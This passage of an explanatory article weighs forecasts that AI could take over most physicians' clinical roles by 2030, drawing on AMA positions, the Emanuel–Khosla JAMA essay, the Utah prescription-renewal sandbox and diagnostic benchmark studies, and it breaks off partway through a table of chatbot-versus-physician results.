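# Could AI Take Over Most Clinical Roles Within a Few Years? The Forecasts and the Evidence

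## What physicians do, and what it would mean for AI to take over

A physician is licensed by the state to diagnose and treat disease. The United States has more than a million active physicians, according to an Association of American Medical Colleges estimate cited in Garvey's *General surgery residents work an average of 75 hours a week*. Software has helped them for decades with narrow tasks, such as flagging abnormal heart tracings. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and hold conversations, are much broader tools. A single program can question a patient, suggest a diagnosis and draft the letter to the insurer.

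Physicians already use LLMs to write notes and look things up, and some people in medicine expect far more. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that AI working alone is likely to give better care than physicians in the thinking parts of medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI. Other forecasters expect AI to remain an aid, or expect law and habit to slow its adoption. Judging between these forecasts requires knowing what physicians do and what would count as AI taking over their work.

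### The parts of the job

*Toolkits for the 13 Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Entering Residency* (Obeso, Brown and colleagues, 2017) covers the activities that medical school graduates must be able to perform when they start hospital training. The first five are taking a history and examining the patient, ranking the possible diagnoses, choosing and interpreting tests, entering orders and prescriptions, and writing up the visit. These are requirements for beginners. A practicing physician also follows people with chronic disease for years and is responsible for what happens to them.

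One patient can illustrate a physician's main tasks. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), the Yale neurologist Lee Schwamm describes someone who wakes up dizzy, with a "dead" arm and trouble speaking. Taking a history means finding out what the patient means by those words, since "dizzy" might describe feeling faint or feeling that the room is spinning. Examining the patient includes pricking the arm with a pin, because people sometimes call a partly paralysed arm numb. Diagnosing starts from a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and here stroke is near the top. Ordering tests means getting a brain scan at once and skipping any test that would only cause delay. Choosing treatment may mean giving a drug that dissolves the clot but can also cause bleeding in the brain. Sometimes a specialist pulls the clot out through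 a catheter.

Then somebody has to coordinate care between the emergency department, the stroke ward and the family doctor, who may treat the patient's high blood pressure for decades. Everyone involved keeps records. A physician is answerable for the result. If the physician sends this patient home and the patient was having a stroke, the patient can sue and the licensing board can act.

The five thinking tasks on which Emanuel and Khosla base their case (eliciting information, making a differential diagnosis, specifying tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease) cover about half of these ten parts. Schwamm does not accept that AI can do even the first. He told Kolata that a chatbot works only on the data someone gives it and cannot extract more from the patient. That disagreement can be tested by seeing whether a program that interviews patients can sort out the dizziness,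 though such a test would not cover the use of the pin.

### Where the hours go

Nobody has timed a physician's week using these ten categories. *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (Berg, 2025) reports the broadest recent figures, from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey for 2024 with nearly 18,000 responses. Physicians reported working 57.8 hours a week, including 27.2 hours on direct patient care, 13 on indirect care such as orders, documentation, test results and referrals, and 7.3 on administration, which includes insurance forms and meetings. These are physicians' own estimates, and they come only from organisations that chose to run the survey.

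Direct observation records physicians' desk work in more detail than their bedside work. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), an observer followed 20 emergency physicians at a large urban hospital for one shift each in 2019. The median physician spent 34.1% of the shift at a computer, 26.9% with patients, 15.9% talking with staff and 9.5% on the phone. Procedures other than reading heart tracings took 0.4%. That figure is probably too low, because the observer waited outside patients' rooms and counted everything that happened inside, including procedures such as stitching a wound, as time with the patient.

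The mix also varies widely by specialty. In *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, the average physician spent 5.8 hours in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patients. Infectious disease specialists spent 8.4 hours and anaesthesiologists 2.5.

The categories also overlap. Observers watched 211 visits in the US Veterans Health Administration for *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*. Record work took up 35% of an average in-person visit, or about eight of its 24 minutes. None of these figures includes diagnosis as a separate category, because physicians diagnose while they talk and type. Any claim that AI can do some percentage of a physician's job therefore depends on a guess about how to divide that time.

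### Four degrees of delegation

Handing a task to AI can mean very different things, depending on when a clinician looks at the decision:

- AI advises. A physician sees the output and makes the decision. This is the AI-assisted physician, and some writers call the arrangement hybrid care.
- AI acts after prior review. The system prepares the decision, and a clinician approves each one before it takes effect.
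- AI acts with retrospective review. The decision takes effect at once, and a clinician checks all the cases, or a sample, afterwards.
- AI acts with no routine review. Nobody looks at an individual case unless something prompts them to, such as a complaint.

In the sense that matters for the forecasts, AI is autonomous if its decisions reach patients without a clinician approving them first, even if a clinician reviews them later.

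A Utah trial moves through several of these degrees. The state runs a regulatory sandbox, which suspends some of its rules for a company during a supervised trial, and one participant, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the agreement has no stage without routine review. The state has since tightened the first step, so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move on, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

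Official scales use the word "autonomous" differently. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set that American physicians use for billing, applies its lowest "autonomous" level to software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must then accept or reject. By the test above, that is advice. At the next level, the action goes ahead unless a physician stops it in time, so it may proceed because the physician was too busy to review it. At the top level, the software starts treatment by itself and continues until someone intervenes. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, has a category of "supervised autonomous" AI, which acts under a licensed human who can step in. That wording could apply whether a physician approves every case or reviews a few a month. When a company describes its product as autonomous, it helps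 to ask when a clinician first sees the decision.

To decide how much AI should do in each clinical task, *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* breaks a workflow into units and grades each one by clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much it depends on a physician's judgment of context. Draft notes are low-risk and easy to check. High-stakes judgments that are hard to verify and hard to undo stay entirely with the physician. The scheme assumes that a human check adds safety, which Emanuel and Khosla deny.

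### Tasks and roles

A task is one separable piece of work, such as renewing a prescription, while a role is the whole job a clinician is responsible for. AI can take over many of the tasks in a role without taking over the role itself.

In this illustration with invented numbers, a physician works 50 hours a week, with 18 spent on records and messages, 22 on talking with patients and deciding what to do, and 10 on examinations and procedures. AI takes over 90% of the hours spent on records and messages, 60% of those spent on talking and deciding, and 5% of those spent on examinations and procedures.

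| Work | Hours a week | Share AI takes | Hours AI takes | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and messages | 18 | 90% | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| Talking and deciding | 22 | 60% | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Examining and procedures | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Total | 50 | 60% | 29.9 | 20.1 |

Somebody has to check the AI's work. If checking takes up a fifth of the time saved, about six hours, the physician gains 23.9 hours, or 48% of the week. The remaining 26.1 hours include nearly all the hands-on work, the conversations that AI did not take over, and the checking. Without any checking, 20.1 hours of work would remain.

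The invented week is fairly close to the one in the AMA survey, in which indirect care and administration together took 20.3 hours. But the time saved depends heavily on the mix of tasks. At the same rates, a surgeon who spends 10 hours on records, 15 on talking and deciding, and 25 on examining and operating would save about 15 hours, or 31%.

The role survives, because a person still examines the patient and is responsible for the outcome. But about 52 such physicians could now look after the same patients as 100 did before, so many could lose their jobs.

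Accountability takes up almost none of a physician's time, but it still keeps the role in place. In Utah, the AI may eventually handle a prescription renewal from start to finish, but the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires every prescription to be issued under the licence of a physician, who is the prescriber of record.

### What would count as a takeover

Emanuel and Khosla conclude that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for thinking tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The "some" in this forecast would be true if AI were ready for a single workflow, even if no one used it.

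Testing the claim that AI will take over most clinical roles within a few years requires defining its terms. A reasonable reading of "take over" is that patients get the care a role exists to provide without a physician approving decisions in advance or being responsible for the case. Under this definition, AI could take over a role even if a doctor still audited 5% of its cases. "Most" should mean more than half of physicians' posts, since counting specialties would give a tiny field the same weight as family medicine. In the United States, that is more than half a million posts. "A few years" can reasonably run to the end of 2030, which is four years from now and the date Emanuel and Khosla chose. The change should also happen in ordinary care, outside pilots.

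By this test, the 50-hour week described above is a very large change but not a takeover. The test also splits the forecast into two separate questions, whether AI working alone gives care at least as good as physicians do, and whether health systems then let it work alone.

### The ladder of evidence

Researchers test medical AI with methods ranging from exams to trials with thousands of patients. Each step up adds some of the difficulty of real practice.

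Examination questions are at the bottom. They supply every relevant fact and have one right answer. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks and noted that LLMs now routinely beat humans on medical licensing exams, but that how well this carries over to practice remains poorly characterised. The design of *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) helps to explain why it might not carry over. Its first level uses multiple-choice questions, and its second uses standardised scenarios with an explicit question and few distractions. Its third uses laboratory records with redundant results, several abnormalities at once and missing background information, so the model has to notice which finding matters before it can apply any guideline.

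The vignette, a written patient case, comes next. It resembles clinical work, but its writer has already decided that the "dead" arm was weak and not numb, which was the hard part in Schwamm's example. Much of the research goes no further than this. Of the 31 studies in the systematic review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 21 used invented vignettes or curated cases, and 12 had no expert for comparison.

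In a simulated consultation, an actor or a program plays the patient, and the AI has to ask for the information it needs. This directly tests whether a chatbot can take a medical history, but not whether the treatment would have worked, because the simulated patient is not ill.

Studies of past records use real cases, but a record contains only what a clinician thought to ask and write down, and the AI cannot ask the patient anything else. Researchers also often count the treating physician's decision as the right answer, so an AI that correctly disagrees with the physician is marked wrong. Few studies use real patient data; *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that only 45 of 187 clearly did.

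In a prospective study, the AI works with patients as they arrive, and researchers follow what happens, including when patients forget things or give up halfway and when staff ignore the system. The Utah pilot is a loose example. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how the same patients would have fared under ordinary care.

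Randomised trials solve that problem by assigning the AI by chance. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), these trials usually compare physicians with LLMs, physicians who have an LLM with physicians who don't, or LLMs alone with LLMs plus physicians. They can measure what the clinician or AI did (process), such as ordering the right test, or what happened to the patient (outcomes). According to the primer, changes in process are easier to attribute to the AI, while outcomes such as death are more meaningful but have many other causes.

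Sample size also gives researchers a reason to measure the care patients get instead of their health outcomes. If AI raises the share of patients who get the right test from 60% to 70%, a trial with about 350 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold. If AI cuts serious complications from 2% to 1.5%, which patients would care about far more, a trial needs about 10,800 patients in each group to have the same chance, and more if it randomises whole clinics.

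How much evidence an AI system needs depends on how much it may do unsupervised. *Accountability for large language models in health care* proposes that delegation be earned through evidence that is proportionate to the clinical stakes and gathered where the system will work. An AI that drafts notes for a physician to correct can reasonably be introduced on evidence from past records. The claim that AI alone gives the best care needs the strongest evidence, a single trial that compares AI alone, physicians alone and physicians using AI on comparable patients and measures health outcomes.

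## Three forecasts and the case for each

Forecasters in 2026 have no trial of that kind, so they argue from smaller studies, many with simulated patients, and from what happened when earlier technologies reached medicine. The three forecasts are that AI alone will provide the best care for most thinking work by about 2030, that physicians will stay in charge and use AI as an aid, and that AI will become capable but law, institutions and habit will hold back its use. Several people support more than one forecast, since they can believe both that AI will soon be better than physicians and that hospitals will be slow to use it.

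### AI alone as the best care

The August 2026 essay in JAMA makes the fullest case for AI working alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and vice provost at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, and with Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. The Khoslas have money at stake, since Neal runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla has described Curai's mission as proving that AI could beat humans at "the core cognitive work of medicine", a claim close to the essay's thesis.

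The argument runs as follows:

1. LLMs already match or beat physicians at five thinking tasks, from eliciting information to managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone at a task, a physician who corrects the AI makes its decisions worse.
4. So AI alone is likely to give better care at these tasks than physicians do, with or without AI, and it will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

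The claim about present ability rests on the authors' review of studies published since January 2024. The table gives one comparison for each task, with figures from Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians. AMIE is a research chatbot that Google built to hold medical consultations.

| Task | What researchers compared | AI | Physicians |
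|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting information | AMIE and physicians in 159 simulated consultations; favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Differential diagnosis | OpenAI's o3 and 20 internists on complex past cases; correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Specifying tests | Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator and physicians on 56 difficult cases; correct diagnoses | About four times as many, at 19.1% lower cost per case | The baseline |
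| Prescribing | AMIE and primary care physicians in simulated consultations; appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |
| Managing chronic disease | A voice-based AI and standard care in a randomised trial of insulin dosing; median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

Only the insulin trial in this table involved patients under treatment, and the physicians competing with Microsoft's system had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, but they think it understates what AI can do. Most of the studies predate reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem in many steps before answering, and researchers often tested a model without setting it up for the clinical task. Emanuel and his co-authors discount a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI,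 because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. They are right that the tested models are largely out of date, but their reply does not address the reliance on simulations.

The prediction of a widening gap depends on physicians getting worse as well as AI getting better. The supporting example is endoscopists, who became worse at finding growths in the bowel after working with AI that helps to spot them. This would make it harder for physicians to supervise AI, because those who use it most would lose some of the skill they need to check it.

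The claim about supervision matters most, because if it is wrong, a hospital could have AI and a physician share every case. The evidence cited for it is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that paired people with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. The pairs did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust and override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts.

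Emanuel illustrated the logic to Southwick with an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to fill in. Suppose a physician reviews 10,000 AI decisions, catches half of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions. (These last two rates are invented.) If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the physician fixes 500 of its 1,000 mistakes and adds 90 new ones, a net gain of 410. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the physician fixes 5 of its 10 mistakes and adds about 100. The physician is behaving in exactly the same way in both cases, but in the second has become the main source of error. In general, review reduces the number of errors only while

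e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the physician catches and w is the share of its correct decisions that the physician wrongly overrules. With c at 50% and w at 1%, review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%. This counts all errors alike. A physician who caught only the lethal ones might still be worth having.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a BMJ journal, uses chess as a precedent. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and programs. The commentary contrasts these results with a long-standing assumption in medical computing, known as the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer do better together. As Charles Friedman formulated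 it in 2009, the theorem compares the pair with the same person unaided. It does not cover the computer working alone, which was hardly an option in medicine then.

The authors also exempt radiology from their forecast, since AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. They accept that robots cannot yet perform surgery, deliver babies or carry out colonoscopies on their own. They also acknowledge that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for example on cases with unusual features. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers down. Within those limits, the authors call the prospect that AI alone may soon give better care "unsettling" but probable.

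Some physicians without a stake in the companies find this plausible. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist and a critic of industry payments to doctors, wrote that AI may well make many medical decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors who override it may do harm. He thinks speed and extent are still open to debate. On the need for a human touch, he suggests that perhaps 5% of an oncologist's week goes on conversations about the end of life, and asks how often an oncologist has to be the one offering comfort when a nurse or a palliative care doctor might do it. He is not much troubled by the Khoslas' financial interests because, he says, most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. His main complaint is that arguing about what AI will do is much less useful than arguing about what to do in clinic tomorrow.

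*The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (Topol, 2026) collects several forecasts from leaders of AI companies that sound bolder. In November 2025 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman predicted that "in the next couple of years" AI developers would build models better at diagnosis than the vast majority of expert clinicians in any discipline. Diagnosis is one of the five tasks, and building such a model doesn't mean anyone will let it treat patients. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that an end to disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. Hassabis and Amodei are forecasting cures, which physicians could still provide.

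### Physicians in charge, with AI as an aid

The AMA published its own view of the future, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), in the same week as the JAMA essay. It commits physicians to five enduring responsibilities: preserving patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession, which includes training its next generation. The Digital Medicine Society, an organisation that promotes digital health tools, supported the work. The two had set out to be more precise. The society's agenda (2026) for a working session in May lists among its aims a statement of physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" and of the boundaries of their role, but the published framework has no list of tasks that AI may not do. The AMA writes that its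 objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

On paper, the AMA's position is closer to that of Emanuel and his colleagues in JAMA than the headlines suggested. The AMA is defending the physician's role, while Emanuel and his colleagues are making claims about tasks, so both could be right if AI did most of the thinking work and a physician stayed answerable for the patient. They disagree about judgment, which the AMA expects to become more important as technology takes over information processing.

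For the stroke patient with the "dead" arm, an AI might estimate the benefits and dangers of the clot-dissolving drug better than any neurologist. But whether to take that risk depends on which outcomes the patient would find bearable, and somebody has to learn that from a frightened family within minutes. According to the AMA, a physician weighs the risks against a person's preferences and goals, then answers for the decision. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department.

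The AMA's formal policies restrict AI more than its framework does. In June 2026 its delegates voted that AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the AMA. They also called for regulations under which physicians would lead any use of AI in health care (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). In October the association published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce 2026, *AMA*). This is softer than the June wording, since a system could in principle earn that authority. A policy adopted in November rules out licensing AI as a physician, according to the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*.

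The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, likewise wants AI limited to "a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Both organisations speak for people whose work AI might take over, so they too have an interest in the answer.

Robert Wachter, a physician who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, drew on more than 100 interviews for his 2026 book *A Giant Leap*. In Tradeoffs' *We can't afford all these humans* (2026), he calls the rapid rise of AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine" and is cautiously optimistic that it will bring a golden age. He argues in KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* that AI does not need to be perfect to do so.

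According to his opponents, Wachter expects AI-aided physicians to provide the highest tier of care, with AI-only care as medicine's "economy class". They summarize his view this way in the opening of their JAMA essay, which Khosla Ventures has reproduced. If the summary is fair, his forecast allows for a great deal of autonomous AI, since most airline passengers fly economy. Patients who cannot get or afford an appointment might see only the AI, and the physician-led tier could be the best care in the country while treating a minority of people.

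Wachter also doesn't think that supervising AI will be easy. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he relays a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law, who asks whether it is fair that the physician is the one who gets sued when the AI is wrong, if it was right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, wants more AI in medicine than the AMA does, but the JAMA essay did not persuade him either. He commented on X that its studies did not take place in real-world medicine, so the case that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven". In his own essay, Topol cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year, which is a reason to want help urgently. In the strongest trials he describes, clinicians used AI in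 their own work. For example, radiologists working with AI found about 30% more breast cancers than radiologists without it. He expects that AI will next write whole imaging reports for a supervising physician to review. In early 2026 he judged that LLMs were not ready for broad medical use, based on stress tests of 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. He also pointed out that nobody has objective data on the benefits and harms to patients who consult chatbots directly.

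Topol hopes AI will write the notes and deal with insurers, giving physicians time to look at their patients again and examine them properly. He fears that administrators will fill the saved time with more appointments, and has called on clinicians to oppose this together. The physician-led future he hopes for therefore depends on who decides how the time is spent, which better software will not determine.

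A reader's comment on Prasad's essay may contain the best argument for keeping a physician involved. In every study where a model beat physicians, the reader wrote, a human expert had first assembled, checked and edited the case. Ordinary medical records aren't prepared this way. A wrong diagnosis from ten years ago can be copied into every later note, and the reader had seen a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The insulin trial is an exception to the reader's claim, but the point holds for the diagnostic comparisons in the table and matches Schwamm's objection to chatbots that take histories.

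This affects whether a physician's review helps. In an experiment, the physician and the AI often read the same tidy case, so the physician has little to add and many chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. At the bedside, the physician may have found that the arm the patient calls numb can feel a pin and is in fact weak. A physician who knows things the AI does not will catch more of its errors and wrongly overrule it less often. Even then, if the AI errs once in 1,000 decisions and the physician catches nine errors in ten, review reduces errors only if the physician wrongly overrules fewer than about nine correct decisions in 10,000. Advocates of AI alone could also answer that a nurse can use the pin and type in the result. The case for a physician then depends on whether finding out what is wrong requires a physician's training. And even if AI does make better decisions, Sumant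 Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, doubts that doing better on measurable processes necessarily means better care.

### AI becomes able, and its use lags

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, made the general case for slow adoption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

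Medicine contains both kinds of task. A pharmacist can check a prescription renewal against a list of rules, but it may not become clear for a year, or ever, whether a tired patient with a normal blood count needed further tests. The commenter on Prasad's essay similarly notes that it is easy to check whether code compiles or a chess move is legal, while the only way to verify one patient's story may be for an expert to read everything. If that is right, hospitals will trust AI much more readily with renewals than with the tired patient, and they could be slow to hand over open-ended work even after AI has become good at it.

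Writers on medicine usually reach the same forecast by looking at history. Turken (2026), in *AI replacing doctors is not the point of AI in medicine*, begins with the productivity paradox, which Wachter has often discussed. This is the long delay between a technology's arrival and any visible gain in output. In the textbook example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

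Electronic health records followed a similar path. People expected them to transform medicine when they could only lay the foundation, an idea Wachter discusses in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026), a podcast interview. Medical AI needs records that a computer can read. Wachter expects change to follow the pattern in the title, so a few years of little change at the start would be weak evidence against a fast change later. This makes the forecast hard to refute before 2030.

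Emanuel, the leading advocate of AI alone, supplies much of the evidence for delay. He told Southwick that three questions need settling before AI is widely used: when regulators should let a system treat people, who is responsible for its mistakes, and who pays. "At the moment, none of them are set up," he said. According to epocrates, American insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, liability rules assume a supervising human, and medical schools still train students for tasks that the JAMA article predicts AI will take over.

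These obstacles also reinforce one another. Emanuel attributes the shortage of studies in real clinics to the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. Without such studies, regulators and insurers have little evidence on which to base the rules. Utah's sandbox is one attempt to break this circle. National regulators are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, issued a discussion paper on assessing devices that use generative AI much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios.

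How soon a system enters routine care depends partly on whether regulators, insurers and hospitals act at the same time or in turn. In a hypothetical case, a large trial shows in 2028 that a system works. Regulators then need two years to clear it, insurers two years to agree on payment, and hospitals two years to arrange malpractice cover and retrain staff. If all three start at once, the system enters routine care in 2030. If each waits for the one before, the same system enters in 2034. In practice, insurers tend to wait for regulators.

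Topol also blames incentives. He argues that payment for medical AI has not kept up with its progress and that the interests of those involved are misaligned, which has delayed useful tools. He sees a "gaping chasm" between research and practice. The AMA is asking lawmakers to write physicians' control into regulation, which, whatever its merits, is another reason to expect delay. The public may also demand more of machines than of doctors. Emanuel thinks people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine", and if he is right, being slightly safer than physicians would not be enough. Sceptics often cite the failed forecast that AI would soon make radiologists redundant.

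Medicine has been quick to adopt AI that works under a physician's supervision. In a March 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI in their work, double the number in 2023. They use it to document conversations, look up research and prepare patients for discharge. None of these uses needs a new law or payment category, because a physician signs for the result. The survey is therefore reasonably consistent with the slow-adoption forecast, which depends on obstacles to AI that acts without a clinician's approval.

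Two facts count against a long delay. Most American physicians now work for an employer, which can bring in a system without persuading each of them separately, as vendors once had to. Patients can also consult AI without a hospital's permission, and Topol describes people who already use chatbots for diagnoses, second opinions and treatment advice. Chatbots cannot order scans or write prescriptions, but if enough people consult them before seeing a physician, some of physicians' thinking work will have moved to AI before any insurer has agreed to pay for it.

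Kapoor and his co-authors expect slow adoption, but they want institutions to reform. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, writing in JAMA, want health systems to start preparing now. Both forecasts can come true, since Emanuel and Baker-Butler predict when AI will be ready and Kapoor and his co-authors predict when it will be used. AI could take over more than half of physicians' posts by the end of 2030 only if it were ready early and institutions moved fast.

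### Where the forecasts part

Seven questions divide the three camps:

- Does AI care make patients healthier? Advocates of AI alone infer that it will from better diagnoses and prescriptions. Topol and Ranji want researchers to measure it in real patients.
- Does a supervising physician make AI safer? The JAMA authors think supervision does harm once the AI is good enough, while the AMA would require it.
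- How much of medicine is physical? The JAMA authors leave procedures out of their forecast, so a physician's role could survive on hands-on work alone if there is enough of it.
- Who is liable when AI harms a patient? The AMA wants a physician to answer for the decision. Those who expect slow adoption think that hospitals will hold back until the law is clear.
- Who may practise medicine? The AMA opposes licensing AI, and AI working alone would need either a licence or a legal way to do without one, as well as someone to pay for its care.
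- Will patients and clinicians accept it? Whyte thinks people with chest pain will want a doctor. Prasad argues that patients' need for a human touch does not require an oncologist's job to stay as it is.
- How quickly will health care change? Even people who agree on every other answer can differ here by a decade, depending on whether they think AI will spread as electronic records did or much faster.

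## How well AI diagnoses

People who expect AI alone to give the best care and those who expect physicians to stay in charge disagree about whether AI already diagnoses as well as physicians do. The slow-adoption forecast could be right in either case.

In the strongest recent studies, AI did much better than physicians on simulated cases and also did better on the records of real emergency patients. In a small study of clinic patients, AI matched physicians on diagnosis, but its plans were less practical.

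### Simulated cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Microsoft researchers built from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The participant, a physician or an AI system, starts with a short summary of the patient and has to find the other facts, which an ordinary vignette would give all at once. At each turn the participant can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. One LLM has the full case and releases a finding only when the participant asks for it, and another compares the final answer with the published diagnosis. Every visit and test adds to an estimated bill.

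Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) uses a single LLM to play a panel of five physicians. One keeps the ranked list of diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the panel's work. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask and what to look for in the physical examination, then orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

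In the 2025 version, the panel mainly lowered costs. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases without the panel, at about $7,850 a case, and in 80% with it, at about $2,400. Physicians were right in 20%, at $2,963, but they had no books or internet.

The journal version, which Science published in October 2026, partly fixes this. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases, while physicians found it in 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references. Microsoft's June 2025 announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, had claimed up to 85% for the AI. The AI's lead is still very large, but Microsoft tested only physicians working alone. The lead would probably shrink further if they could consult a specialist, as they would in a hospital.

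The choice of cases also favors AI. The journal publishes unusual cases, so every patient has something wrong, usually something rare. A program that always suspects a rare disease would do well on this test but would order far too many scans in a family practice. Microsoft therefore added a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the underlying LLM and that the system's gains are limited on emergency cases. When the original case report omits a test result, the LLM that holds the file can make up a plausible one, so part of the evidence in each case may be invented.

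*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) compares Doctorina, a commercial chatbot for patients, with eight Polish physicians and four general-purpose LLMs. Clinicians outside the company wrote 150 cases in Polish, choosing common conditions in roughly the proportions that the national health service records. Each physician and AI system read an opening complaint of a sentence or two, then questioned a simulated patient, which an LLM played from a list of permitted facts. Each then gave a diagnosis, a plan for tests and a first treatment, and other physicians graded these from excellent to very poor.

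| Contestant | Right diagnosis ranked first | Test plans graded poor or very poor | Treatments graded poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 20.7% | 26.3% |

Six of the nine authors work for Doctorina, helped to build it or advise it, and one is a co-founder. The design also gave the product several small advantages. The graders could see which answers came from Doctorina, and each answer usually had only one grader. The company's development lead identified which two of the four runs used the right version of the software, and the authors based their main result on whichever of those two had fewer technical failures. Doctorina's lead over the physicians was similar in the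 other run.

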